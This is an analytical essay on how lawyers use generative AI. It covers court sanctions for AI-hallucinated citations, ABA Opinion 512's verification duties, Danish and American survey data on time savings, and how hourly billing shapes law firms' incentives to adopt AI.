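The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). A separate British tracker had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

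These figures count court decisions, most of which involve people representing themselves. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which a party only alleged this. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

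Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's records as of 12 October 2026. It found 587 that involved a lawyer: four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 and one without a date. Charlotin recorded a professional sanction in 116 of them. In 158 the lawyer had to pay money, and the median amount was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Most entries do not identify the AI tool. Among those that do, ChatGPT is the most common, and 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

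Other penalties can do more harm than fines. In June 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The lawyer would have had to check the trial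 record to catch that error, because a citation lookup would not have helped.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures will probably rise, because the fourth quarter is incomplete and he often adds decisions some time after courts issue them. Judges may also have stopped writing about AI errors that no longer surprise them. Still, the number fell 19 percent from the first quarter to the third, probably because the tools improved or lawyers became more careful.

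The 361 American entries for 2026 amount to only about one for every 2,400 lawyers' jobs in the country. Even if each had led to the median payment, the cost would be about $1.25 per lawyer. Fines that small cannot explain why anyone would spend two hours checking a memo. The risk of a suspension, a lost client or a malpractice claim is a stronger reason, and so is the wish to get the client's case right. The rate may also be low partly because most lawyers already check, so it does not show what would happen if they stopped.

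### What Opinion 512 requires

In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the main national organisation of American lawyers, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. The opinion interprets the association's model rules, which states adapt for their own use, so it guides regulators but is not binding. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, fees and supervision of staff. It says managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on their firms' use of AI, and that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent checking may breach the duty of competence.

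Under the opinion, the amount of checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill). In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

This weakens the common argument that better models will never shorten checking because the lawyer remains responsible. A partner is also responsible for an associate's work, but she relies on what she knows of the associate instead of rereading every case the associate cites. If a firm can build up a similar record for a tool, its lawyers can check a sample instead of everything, and C in the formula falls along with p. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly argues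 that legal AI is of limited use on its own below a certain level of dependability, which is hard to define, and becomes immensely powerful above it. In the formula, the saving would jump once lawyers trusted a tool enough to stop reading every line.

I expect the jump to come later for some work than for other work, for two reasons. First, an associate can explain why she left a case out and has her own career at stake, whereas a firm's record of how a tool has performed may be out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model. Second, a lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and courts have treated a single invented case as a breach. Checking only a sample of the citations in a brief is therefore risky, while sampling a contract review may be proper. Among the invoices from the largest firms that Remus and Levy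 studied, document review and due diligence made up about 6 percent of hours and legal writing about 11 percent, so the work where lawyers can most easily cut back on checking is the smaller of the two.

AI can also do some of the checking. Grupen and colleagues found that models that reviewed and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average on the Legal Agent Benchmark, while those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. That difference is considerable when the best score was 7.1 percent, but it doesn't prove that reviewing raised the scores, since better models may simply review more. AI helps the lawyer most when it makes her own check quicker, for example by putting a quotation from the source beside each claim. In the trial on default judgments in Los Angeles, the assistant supplied such quotations, and the students who used it were faster and more accurate.

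### Doctors, accountants and scientists

Doctors and accountants, like lawyers, can lose their licences or be sued over errors, so if liability held lawyers back, these professions should gain little too. In the Real-Time Population Survey, healthcare practitioners saved a smaller share of their hours than the average worker in the spring of 2026. But the business and finance group, which includes accountants, saved more than average, and legal workers saved even more.

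The healthcare figure is weak support for the liability explanation, since nurses, pharmacists and surgeons spend much of the day on work that a language model cannot do. The business and finance group is also a poor stand-in for accountants, because it includes many people who carry no personal liability, such as market researchers.

Anthropic's ranking does not fit the explanation either, because scientists were at the bottom along with legal workers, and most scientists have no licence to lose and no client who can sue them. Like lawyers, though, they make claims that are slow to verify. A scientist who asks AI about earlier research has to read the papers, as a lawyer has to read the cases. Anthropic reports that one accountant in the same survey had used AI to build a tool that cut a two-hour financing task to 15 minutes. An accountant can test such a tool on last month's figures, where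 she already knows the answer, and then use it every month without repeating the whole check, whereas a lawyer who asks for a new memo each time has to check each one.

One anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests a better version of the explanation, in which the burden of checking depends on how quickly someone can verify a result and how often she can reuse it. Liability determines how thorough she has to be. If so, lawyers should save considerable time on document review, standard forms and searches through long files, but little on advice and briefs. The limited evidence from trials on legal tasks fits this pattern.

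The need to check AI output could explain why lawyers save less time than the speed of the models would suggest, but not why they would gain least, because scientists, auditors and engineers have to check their work as well.

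## How often lawyers use AI, and how much each day of use saves

Checking AI output reduces the time a lawyer saves with each use, but her saving over a year also depends on how often she uses AI. In Danish survey data from late 2024, legal professionals who used a chatbot saved slightly more time per day of use than the average user in highly exposed occupations, but they used it on fewer days.

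### What exposure scores predict

Lawyers use AI less than their exposure to it would suggest. Teutloff and colleagues ranked Danish legal professionals first for exposure to language models, using scores that Felten and colleagues had built from abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, from written comprehension to strength, and rates how much the job relies on each. In 2021 Felten and colleagues asked about 2,000 people on an online marketplace for small paid jobs how closely each ability relates to ten kinds of AI, including language modelling. An occupation's score is the average of these judgements, weighted by how much the job relies on each ability and rescaled so that the average American occupation scores zero.

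Lawyers and judges score high because their work depends on reading, writing and reasoning. But the score does not measure whether AI reasons well enough to save a lawyer time, and it is based on judgements people made before ChatGPT existed.

Law comes out lower in scores built from tasks. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon's analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, starts from a classification by Eloundou and colleagues that sorts tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality. It counts a task as zero if AI could do less than half of it, 70 percent if AI could do 50 to 90 percent, 95 percent if AI could do 90 to 99 percent, and 100 percent if AI could do all of it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. For example, if AI could do 0, 40, 60 and 95 percent of a job's four tasks respectively, the job would score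 (0 + 0 + 70 + 95) / 4, or about 41 percent.

By this method, 47.5 percent of the work in American legal occupations is within AI's reach, which puts law sixth of 22 groups. Office and administrative support comes first with 75.5 percent, followed by business and finance with 68.4 percent and computing with 62.6 percent. Lawyers read and write in almost all their work, which raises their score on measures based on abilities, but AI can do most of the work in only some of their tasks. The cut-off also matters, because trial preparation would count as zero if AI could do 40 percent of it, even though handing over that much would save a lawyer a good deal of time.

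To estimate savings from exposure, Arnon assumes that businesses will find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of exposed work and that automation will at first cut the labour cost of that work by 25 percent. If both averages held in law, full adoption would save about 2.7 percent of labour costs (0.475 × 0.23 × 0.25). American legal workers already reported saving 3.5 percent of their hours in the spring of 2026, so either the assumptions are too low for law or legal workers overestimate their savings.

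Bick and colleagues compared several scores of occupations' exposure to AI with the AI use that American workers reported between August 2025 and May 2026. The best predictor, a score by Felten and colleagues, accounted for 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. The narrowest of three scores by Eloundou and colleagues accounted for less than 5 percent. The largest prediction errors were in office jobs. Exposure implied that 54 percent of receptionists would be using AI, but only 7.6 percent were. Occupation explains less than a fifth of the differences between individual workers in whether they use AI.

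### What Danish workers reported

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, shows how much of each occupation's time saving comes from frequent use and how much from large savings on each day of use. In November and December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human resources (HR) staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 2,100 of the respondents were legal professionals according to official registers, compared with perhaps 35 legal workers in each round of the American survey, so the Danish figures for law are much less likely to be due to chance.

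Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether the people who answered were unusual by randomly varying the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes persuaded more people to respond but hardly changed the share who said they used AI, which suggests that people who need more persuading are not very different.

Respondents who had used a chatbot for work chose a bracket for the time they saved on a day of use. The researchers counted "up to 15 minutes" as 7.5 minutes, "15 to 60 minutes" as 37.5, and anything over an hour as 90, and divided the result by an eight-hour day. They also converted frequency of use into a share of workdays, counting daily users as using AI on every workday, weekly users on one in five, monthly users on about one in 22, and people who had used it a few times on one in 65.

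The share of all working hours saved then follows from an identity:

share of hours saved = (average saving per day of use × average share of days used) + covariance

The covariance is needed because multiplying average use by average savings gives the wrong total when the two are related. Suppose one lawyer uses AI every day and saves 10 percent of each day, while a colleague uses it one day in five and saves 5 percent of those days. On average, they use AI on 60 percent of days and save 7.5 percent per day of use, which multiplies to 4.5 percent. But the first lawyer saves 10 percent of her total hours and the second saves 1 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent, and the covariance is the one-point difference. It is positive when people who use AI more often also save more each time, as they did in every occupation in the survey.

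The table covers people who have ever used a chatbot for work. All but the last column describe users whose employers encourage it.

| Occupation | Saving per day of use (% of day) | Days used (% of workdays) | Covariance (points) | Hours saved, use encouraged (%) | Hours saved, use not encouraged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 10.9 | 51.5 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Software development | 9.3 | 56.7 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
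| Human resources | 8.1 | 40.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| IT support | 7.5 | 40.7 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Customer service | 6.6 | 43.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Legal professionals | 7.4 | 33.6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Office clerks | 6.5 | 30.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Journalism | 5.0 | 37.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Financial advice | 5.3 | 28.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Accounting | 5.5 | 28.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Teaching | 4.9 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
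| All | 7.0 | 36.9 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Legal professionals whose employers encourage AI use save an average of 7.4 percent of their working time on days they use it, or about 35 minutes, and they use it on 33.6 percent of workdays. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 2.5 percent of all working time. The covariance adds another 0.8 points, because people who use AI more often also tend to save more on each day of use. The total is 3.3 percent, or 79 minutes in a 40-hour week. Where employers do not encourage use, it is 1.8 percent, or 43 minutes.

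Legal professionals rank fifth of the 11 occupations for the saving per day of AI use but seventh for how often they use it. The gap is wider where employers do not encourage AI use. Legal professionals there rank fourth for the saving per day, at 6.5 percent, and ninth for frequency, at 16.6 percent of workdays.

If legal professionals used AI as often as software developers and everything else stayed the same, they would save about 5.0 percent of their hours (0.074 × 0.567 + 0.008). That would close about half the gap between their 3.3 percent and the developers' 6.5 percent. The rest is because developers save more on each day of use and have a larger covariance. The estimate is probably too high, because lawyers presumably already use AI on the days when it helps most, so extra days would save less. But lawyers who used AI more might also get better at it.

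Frequency of use also explains most of the difference in savings between legal professionals who are encouraged to use AI and those who are not. If those without encouragement used AI as often as those with it, but kept their smaller saving per day of use, they would save 2.9 percent instead of 1.8 percent. That would close nearly three quarters of the gap with the encouraged group, which saves 3.3 percent.

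Encouragement may not cause all of this, because Humlum and Vestergaard did not assign it at random. Its links to AI use and reported benefits barely changed when they allowed for differences in firms and in workers' tasks. But when they measured encouragement by what a worker's colleagues said about the employer, the associated increase in the share of users who reported saving any time fell from 10 percentage points to about 5. Workers who find AI useful may be more likely to notice or remember that their employer encourages it.

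The March 2026 version gives one average for each occupation, combining workers whose employers encourage AI use with those whose employers don't. Legal professionals who use AI save 2.6 percent of their hours, compared with 3.0 percent for users across all 11 occupations, and law again ranks sixth. The legal figure is about halfway between 1.8 and 3.3 percent, which is consistent with roughly half of the legal users working for employers that encourage AI. Among legal users, 78 percent save some time and 54 percent report better work, both slightly above average.

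These savings depend on the value the researchers chose for the top bracket. About 18 percent of legal users said they saved more than an hour on a day of use. The researchers counted each of them as saving 90 minutes, which accounts for about 16 minutes, or roughly half, of the average saving per day of use in law. If the true figure for the bracket were two hours, the average in law would rise by about five minutes, but the gap with marketing and software would widen because a larger share of people in those occupations are in the top bracket.

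### Why trials show larger gains

In the 2025 version of the Danish study, AI users saved 2.8 percent of their hours on average, while the trials in customer support, writing and software found gains of 15 percent or more. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that researchers have run trials mainly in the occupations where AI helps most. Their own respondents reported some of the largest savings in those occupations, and about half as much in teaching, accounting and financial advice.

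Trials also give people a task on which AI is useful from start to finish, whereas the typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day. On those days, users spent 5 to 6 percent of their working hours actively using it. People in a trial also have the tool, permission to use it and often some training, while many workers have none of these. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that trials may show what AI does when an employer introduces it carefully.

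Two further points make the difference harder to explain. People who choose to use AI probably expect to benefit from it, so they should gain more than people whom researchers assign to it at random. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite research on Microsoft Copilot suggesting that workers may exaggerate their savings, which would make the true difference even larger.

For lawyers, the choice of occupations explains little of the gap between the trials and the survey, because trials on legal tasks have found cuts in time of 12 to 37 percent. The share of the day that AI can help with explains more. At the average cut of 22 percent that Choi and colleagues found with GPT-4, a lawyer would save 35 minutes by using AI on work that would otherwise take about two hours and 40 minutes. That is a plausible amount of drafting and reading for a day when she has a reason to use a chatbot. She would save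 nothing on the two days out of three when she does not use it. The trials and the survey can therefore both be right, and a saving of 3 percent a week is not evidence that AI does legal tasks badly.

### Why lawyers use AI on fewer days

In Bick and colleagues' account, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the obstacles to adopting it. Some obstacles are the same for everyone who does the task, for example because it involves confidential data. Others are specific to the person, such as a lack of skill or interest, and the rest vary from task to task for the same person. An occupation can therefore have large gains but low use if the obstacles to using AI for its tasks are large, which describes law well.

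Confidentiality makes it harder for lawyers to use AI. Many employers restricted ChatGPT at first because they worried about confidential data and inaccurate answers. Lawyers also have a professional duty to keep clients' information secret, and the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 applies that duty to AI. They must protect legal privilege too, the rule that lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with her lawyer. A client can lose privilege if the communication reaches an outsider, so a lawyer who pastes a client's email into a public chatbot may be putting that privilege at risk. Using a tool under a contract that protects the data reduces the risk, but then the lawyer can use AI only if her employer has bought such a tool.

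Evidence from other occupations is mixed on whether confidentiality limits AI use. Financial advisers and accountants also handle sensitive information, and where employers encourage AI they use it on fewer than three days in ten. But HR staff, who handle salaries and complaints, use it on four days in ten. Handling such information evidently does not prevent frequent use, perhaps because much HR work, such as drafting job advertisements, involves none.

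Outright bans were rare by late 2024 and covered only about 6 percent of workers in the 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard note that bans persisted in law because the work requires accurate facts. Where employers forbid chatbots, the share of workers who have used one is still about a third of the usual level. Unless bans are far more common in law than elsewhere, they can explain only a small part of the difference in frequency of use.

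Lack of encouragement probably matters more, since encouraged legal professionals use AI on twice as many days. Public employers are about 4 percentage points less likely than private ones to encourage it, and 56 percent of Danish legal professionals work in the public sector, according to the March 2026 version. However, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. Similar employers have made very different choices about the same kind of worker, which suggests that many could encourage AI if they wanted to.

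Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers whose employers offered training but no encouragement used AI more but did not see larger benefits. Users who had only training were 6.5 percentage points less likely to report saving time than users whose employers had done nothing. The researchers think some of this training aims to prevent misuse rather than raise productivity, because trained workers more often reported new tasks in ethics and compliance. A law firm that mainly teaches its lawyers what they must not do with AI might see the same result.

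Some Danish legal professionals reported that AI also created new tasks for them, such as writing their organisation's AI policy, checking AI drafts for accuracy, and making sure that using the tools doesn't breach confidentiality. Across the 11 occupations, about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or complying with rules. A lawyer who saves half an hour on a contract but spends an afternoon on the firm's AI guidelines may not count that afternoon when she estimates how much time AI saves her.

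Finally, some legal work suits AI less well. At the largest firms in Remus and Levy's invoices, court appearances and preparation, advising clients, negotiation and other communications made up 35 percent of billed hours. A chatbot can help a lawyer prepare for a hearing or a meeting, but it cannot attend for her, so she may have no use for AI on days she spends in court or with clients. This would reduce the share of days on which lawyers use AI without reducing the time they save on the days they do use it, which is the pattern in the Danish figures. But bans, confidentiality and a lack of encouragement could produce the same pattern, and the survey data are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

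### Whether the gap has closed since 2024

The gap between what AI could do for lawyers and how much they use it has probably narrowed since 2024 but has not closed. The March 2026 version of the Danish study still uses the survey from late 2024, so the newer evidence is American, and little of it is about lawyers alone.

Use has risen quickly among workers in general. Arnon cites a figure of 26.4 percent for the share of American workers who used generative AI for their job in the second half of 2024, and Bick and colleagues put the share at 45 percent in May 2026. The average time users spent with AI at work each week stayed flat from November 2024, so growth has come more from new users than from heavier use. In Denmark, though, lawyers who used AI fell short in how often they used it.

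In Bloomberg Law's 2026 survey, 83 percent of lawyers use AI, but that may include people who use it once a month. The task-level data from Bick and colleagues are more informative. About half of the American workers who do legal research regularly use AI for it, which is not far below the highest rate for any detailed task, 61.3 percent for reading documents to gather technical information. The rate for checking documents for accuracy or compliance is much lower.

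Law has also risen from near the bottom to near the top of the American survey's ranking of time savings. This is weak evidence of a change because each round included so few legal workers. The ranking is not comparable with the Danish figures, which leave out people who have never used AI.

Lawyers will probably keep extending their use of AI to more tasks. Bick and colleagues found that the task alone explains 11 percent of the differences in whether workers use AI for it, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Some people use AI for most of what they do, while others doing the same work hardly use it. Experience seems to be one reason. Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, out of the average 4.7 tasks that workers perform.

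Early starters may be keener on technology, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks happen to be ones for which many people use AI. Within the same broad occupation, a worker who uses AI for 10 percentage points more of her other tasks is about 5 points more likely to use it for any given task. This suggests that learning to use AI on one task makes people more likely to try it on another. A lawyer who now uses AI only for research may therefore start drafting with it too, if her employer and clients allow it.

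## Hourly billing and who keeps the saved time

A lawyer in private practice may have little reason to work faster with AI, even when her employer and clients allow it, because most American law firms bill mainly by the hour. If she finishes a contract two hours sooner, the firm bills two fewer hours. Whether this slows the use of AI depends on how firms earn money and what they do with the saved hours.

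### How a law firm earns money

A firm that bills by the hour earns the hours its lawyers work for clients multiplied by their hourly rates, minus any time it doesn't charge for and any amounts clients don't pay. Equity partners own the firm and share the profit. Associates are salaried lawyers, usually earlier in their careers, and non-equity partners have the title but no ownership. An hour of an associate's work brings in far more than it costs, so equity partners earn more when the firm sells more of other lawyers' hours per equity partner. Firms call this leverage. In the spring of 2026, non-equity partners' hours reached their highest level relative to equity partners' since late 2018, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), a quarterly index of law-firm finances.

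Firms usually give associates a target for billable hours, and bonuses and promotion may depend on it. If an associate has a target of 2,000 hours a year and AI saves her 3.5 percent of them, the share that American legal workers reported in the spring of 2026, she has to find 70 more hours of billable work. If the partners have a backlog, she picks up the next file and nobody loses, but if work is scarce, she misses her target because she worked faster. The incentive against saving time is therefore weakest when firms are busy, as they have been since 2025.

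Law firms are not paid for much of their lawyers' working day. The average lawyer recorded 39 percent of an eight-hour day, or about three hours, as billable in 2025, according to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), which uses records from firms that run on Clio's software. Firms then write off part of what their lawyers record, for example when a partner thinks an associate took too long. Associates' average realization, the share of the value of their recorded work that the firm is paid for, is 85.6 percent, according to LawSites' (2026) summary of Thomson Reuters data.

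### One hundred contracts

Suppose a firm drafts 100 contracts at 10 hours each and $400 an hour, and earns $400,000. AI then cuts the time to 8 hours per contract, including checking. At the same rate, revenue falls to $320,000, because under Opinion 512 lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they worked. To earn $400,000 again, the firm must raise its rate by 25 percent or sell 25 percent more work. With a fixed fee of $4,000 per contract, it would still earn $400,000.

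| Arrangement | Contracts | Hours | Client pays per contract | Revenue | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | $4,000 | $400,000 | $400 |
| Hourly, same rate | 100 | 800 | $3,200 | $320,000 | $400 |
| Hourly, rate raised to $500 | 100 | 800 | $4,000 | $400,000 | $500 |
| Hourly, 25 more contracts | 125 | 1,000 | $3,200 | $400,000 | $400 |
| Fixed fee of $4,000 | 100 | 800 | $4,000 | $400,000 | $500 |
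| Fixed fee cut to $3,200 to match a rival | 100 | 800 | $3,200 | $320,000 | $400 |

With AI, output per hour is 25 percent higher in every case, because each contract takes eight hours instead of ten. The billing method does not change that gain, only who receives it first. Under hourly billing the client does, unless the firm raises its rate. Under a fixed fee the firm does, until a competitor offers a lower price. (Whether official statistics would record any of this depends on how they treat the change in price.)

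Profit can fall by a larger percentage than revenue, because salaries don't fall when associates work faster. If the firm's lawyers and offices cost $150,000 for this work, its profit drops 32 percent, from $250,000 to $170,000, unless it finds other work for the lawyers in the 200 spare hours.

Law firms also use "productivity" to mean billable hours per lawyer. By that measure, the firm in the example has become 20 percent less productive, although it produces 25 percent more per hour. A managing partner who tracks billable hours would see AI as a problem.

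The rate rise a firm needs to keep its revenue the same grows faster than the time saved. A saving of 3.5 percent needs a rise of 3.6 percent, but a saving of 20 percent needs 25 percent. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) gives the example of a brief that used to take ten hours and now takes five or less, so the firm would have to double its rate. Average rates at the firms it covers rose 7.3 percent in 2025, more than enough to offset the time savings that legal workers currently report. Firms would probably have raised their rates without AI, though, so a firm that saves time still earns less than it would have with the same rate rise and no time saved.

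### Who says that hourly billing discourages speed

Clio warned in a 2025 report that hourly billing can discourage efficiency and may penalise lawyers who use AI to finish sooner, according to 2Civility. Thomson Reuters describes a conflict between firms' heavy spending on AI and an hourly model that may no longer reflect what clients receive. In an article on billing targets, it also complains that the benefits of AI go entirely to law firms' profits while clients pay premium rates. If hourly billing simply penalised faster work, those benefits should go to clients. Both complaints can be right only if firms raise their rates enough to recover the revenue from the lost hours.

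Clio and Thomson Reuters both sell AI tools to lawyers, and a firm that gives up hourly billing has more reason to buy them. Their data therefore call for caution, as do most data on this subject. 8am sells billing and payment software, Everlaw sells software for searching documents in litigation, and LEAP sells practice-management software. Wells Fargo, whose surveys of large firms are the main alternative, is a bank with a group that specialises in law firms.

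The argument is sound for the few firms that have no other work to do, cannot raise their rates and face no competition.

### Clients and competitors

A client who can get the contract from another firm for $3,200 has little reason to pay $4,000, so a firm that refuses to use AI may lose the whole fee instead of a fifth of it. That risk depends on clients comparing prices, as they did in 2025. Standard rates averaged more than $1,000 an hour at the Am Law 100, the hundred American firms with the highest revenue, and about $600 elsewhere. Thomson Reuters found that companies moved routine and some moderately complex work to the cheaper firms. In the second half of the year, billable hours grew by nearly 5 percent at midsize firms and by less than 2 percent at the Am Law 100. Clients evidently respond to hourly rates, but they find it harder to judge whether a contract should take ten hours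 or eight, so competition on speed is probably weaker.

Clients also took longer to pay and pushed for deeper discounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Large law firms post strong Q1 gains despite slower collections* (2026), which draws on what over 100 of the largest firms told Wells Fargo. Standard rates rose by double-digit percentages in the first half of the year, but realized rates rose only 7.3 percent, down from 9 percent a year earlier. Above the Law (2026) attributes a small part of the gap to discounts and most of it to work that firms had done but not yet been paid for.

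Evidence conflicts on whether clients have received savings from AI. *New Research* (Pasternak, 2026) summarises an Everlaw survey of 300 in-house legal professionals in the United States, published in October 2026. In it, 13 percent reported significant savings from their outside firms' use of AI, 56 percent moderate savings, 23 percent slight savings and 8 percent none. A year earlier, 59 percent of respondents had noticed no savings, according to Everlaw's *Industry Observers Predict GenAI Will Disrupt Client-Firm Relationships and Billing Models*. That survey covered 657 people in 30 countries, so some of the change may come from asking different people. An in-house lawyer's impression that bills are lower than they would have been without AI is also hard to check, and law firms' revenue rose by more than 12 percent over the same period.

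The only one of these surveys from a regulator points the other way. The research centre of the legal regulator in Victoria, Australia, surveyed more than 2,200 lawyers. *Who is really benefiting from the legal AI boom?* (Neilson, 2026) reports that over half used AI in their work, up from 37 percent in 2025, but few had cut prices because of it. Either the lawyers are keeping the gain or there is not yet much to share.

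### Time that nobody was paying for

A firm loses no revenue when AI saves hours that it would not have been paid for. In the example of the 100 contracts, if associates do the work and the firm is paid for only 85.6 percent of their 1,000 hours, it earns $342,400. In the best case, the 200 hours that AI removes include all 144 that the firm would have written off, and the firm still earns $320,000, a loss of 6.5 percent instead of 20 percent. If clients refuse to pay for the same share of the remaining 800 hours as before, revenue falls by 20 percent. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters argues AI can take over the work that firms were not being paid for while associates do something more valuable.

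Billing records from smaller firms are consistent with this. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes 8am's analysis of data from more than 60,000 mostly small firms. Firms with 11 or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier but billed nearly 12 percent more, because the share of recorded time they invoiced rose from 44 to 49 percent. AI could have caused this by removing the least productive hours, but better bookkeeping would produce the same pattern, and 8am does not attribute the change to AI. Among solo lawyers, recorded hours rose almost 9 percent and the billed share fell from 70 to 69 percent.

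AI may also free lawyers from work that was never billable. In LEAP's survey of 700 legal professionals in six countries, 42 percent spent two to five hours a day on administration (Hendry 2026, *AI tools deliver highest profitability gains for Canadian law firms*). Under hourly billing, a lawyer who shifts half an hour of that to client work earns more. Clio projects that the billable share of the day will rise from 39 percent in 2025 to 42 percent in 2026, or about 14 more minutes a day. If AI were mainly shrinking billable work, one would expect the share to fall. But the share has been rising since 2016, when it was 28 percent, so the increase began long before generative AI.

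Lawyers who bill by the hour can also spend the saved time on the same contract, by rereading the draft or adding a clause they would have left out. The client then pays the same price for better work.

### Hours and rates since 2025

Large firms are billing more hours. They would be billing fewer if AI had cut the amount of work that clients pay for. Thomson Reuters' data for 2025 cover 184 American firms, and its *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) continues the series. Wells Fargo's figures come from two ABA Journal articles, *Revenue, billing rates and demand all up at law firms in 2025* and *Surge in BigLaw's first-quarter revenues, new Wells Fargo data shows* (2026).

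| Growth on a year earlier | Billable hours (%) | Billing rates (%) | Revenue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Thomson Reuters | 1.9 | 7.3 | About 9, from hours and rates |
| 2025, Wells Fargo | 3.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 to 13.3, depending on the size of firm |
| First quarter of 2026, Thomson Reuters | 2.7 | 7.0 | About 10, from hours and rates |
| First quarter of 2026, Wells Fargo | 4.5 | 11.4 | 13.1 |

Wells Fargo and Thomson Reuters cover different firms, and Wells Fargo reports list prices while Thomson Reuters uses the rates at which lawyers actually worked. Both show that most of the extra revenue came from higher rates.

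These figures can't isolate the effect of AI, because tariffs, trade wars and changes in regulation sent clients to their lawyers in 2025, and hours might have grown faster without AI. The figures do show that the industry as a whole has not suffered the loss in the second row of the contract example. Firms also don't openly charge more on the grounds that AI makes each hour more valuable. Thomson Reuters found that law firm leaders were worried about proving they were still worth their current rates.

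Associates' hours rose solidly in the second quarter of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters, although they should be the first to fall because associates do much of the drafting, research and document review that AI speeds up. Non-equity partners' hours rose more, while equity partners worked fewer hours. Midsize firms and those ranked 101 to 200 by revenue had also increased their headcount by more than 8 percent since January 2023, which suggests they did not expect AI to leave their associates without work.

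Thomson Reuters warned in January that demand might contract by the middle of 2026, but in August the year was on course to be the strongest for billable hours since 2021. A recession would be a much harder test of the argument about incentives, because firms would have no backlog to fill the hours that AI saves.

Small firms are less able to recover lost hours through higher rates. In the 8am data, only firms with six to ten employees raised their rates, by 4.3 percent, while rates at the other three sizes of firm were unchanged. The revenue figures in Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* fit this. Fewer than a third of solo and small firms had increased their revenue with AI, compared with nearly 60 percent of the largest firms. The largest firms also use more specialised tools and were more likely to have changed their prices, so rates are only one possible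 reason for the gap.

In Clio's later, more optimistic report, 64 percent of legal professionals at firms that use AI report a positive effect on revenue, up from 36 percent in 2025. Clio also finds that firms using its own AI product record 8.1 percent more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms without it, or about $1,800 a month. This may be because growing firms are more willing to buy new software, and Clio profits from the comparison. Still, if AI cost hourly firms a lot of revenue, these figures would probably show some sign of it.

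### Whether fixed fees are spreading

If the argument about incentives is right, firms that use AI should move towards fixed fees to keep the gain. In the United States they have hardly begun to do so. In 8am's data, 47.7 percent of firms billed only by the hour in the first half of 2026, up from 46.6 percent a year earlier. Another 10.3 percent charged only flat fees, up from 9.7 percent, and the rest used both. Ambrogi reports that flat fees made up 15 percent of invoices, down from 16 percent.

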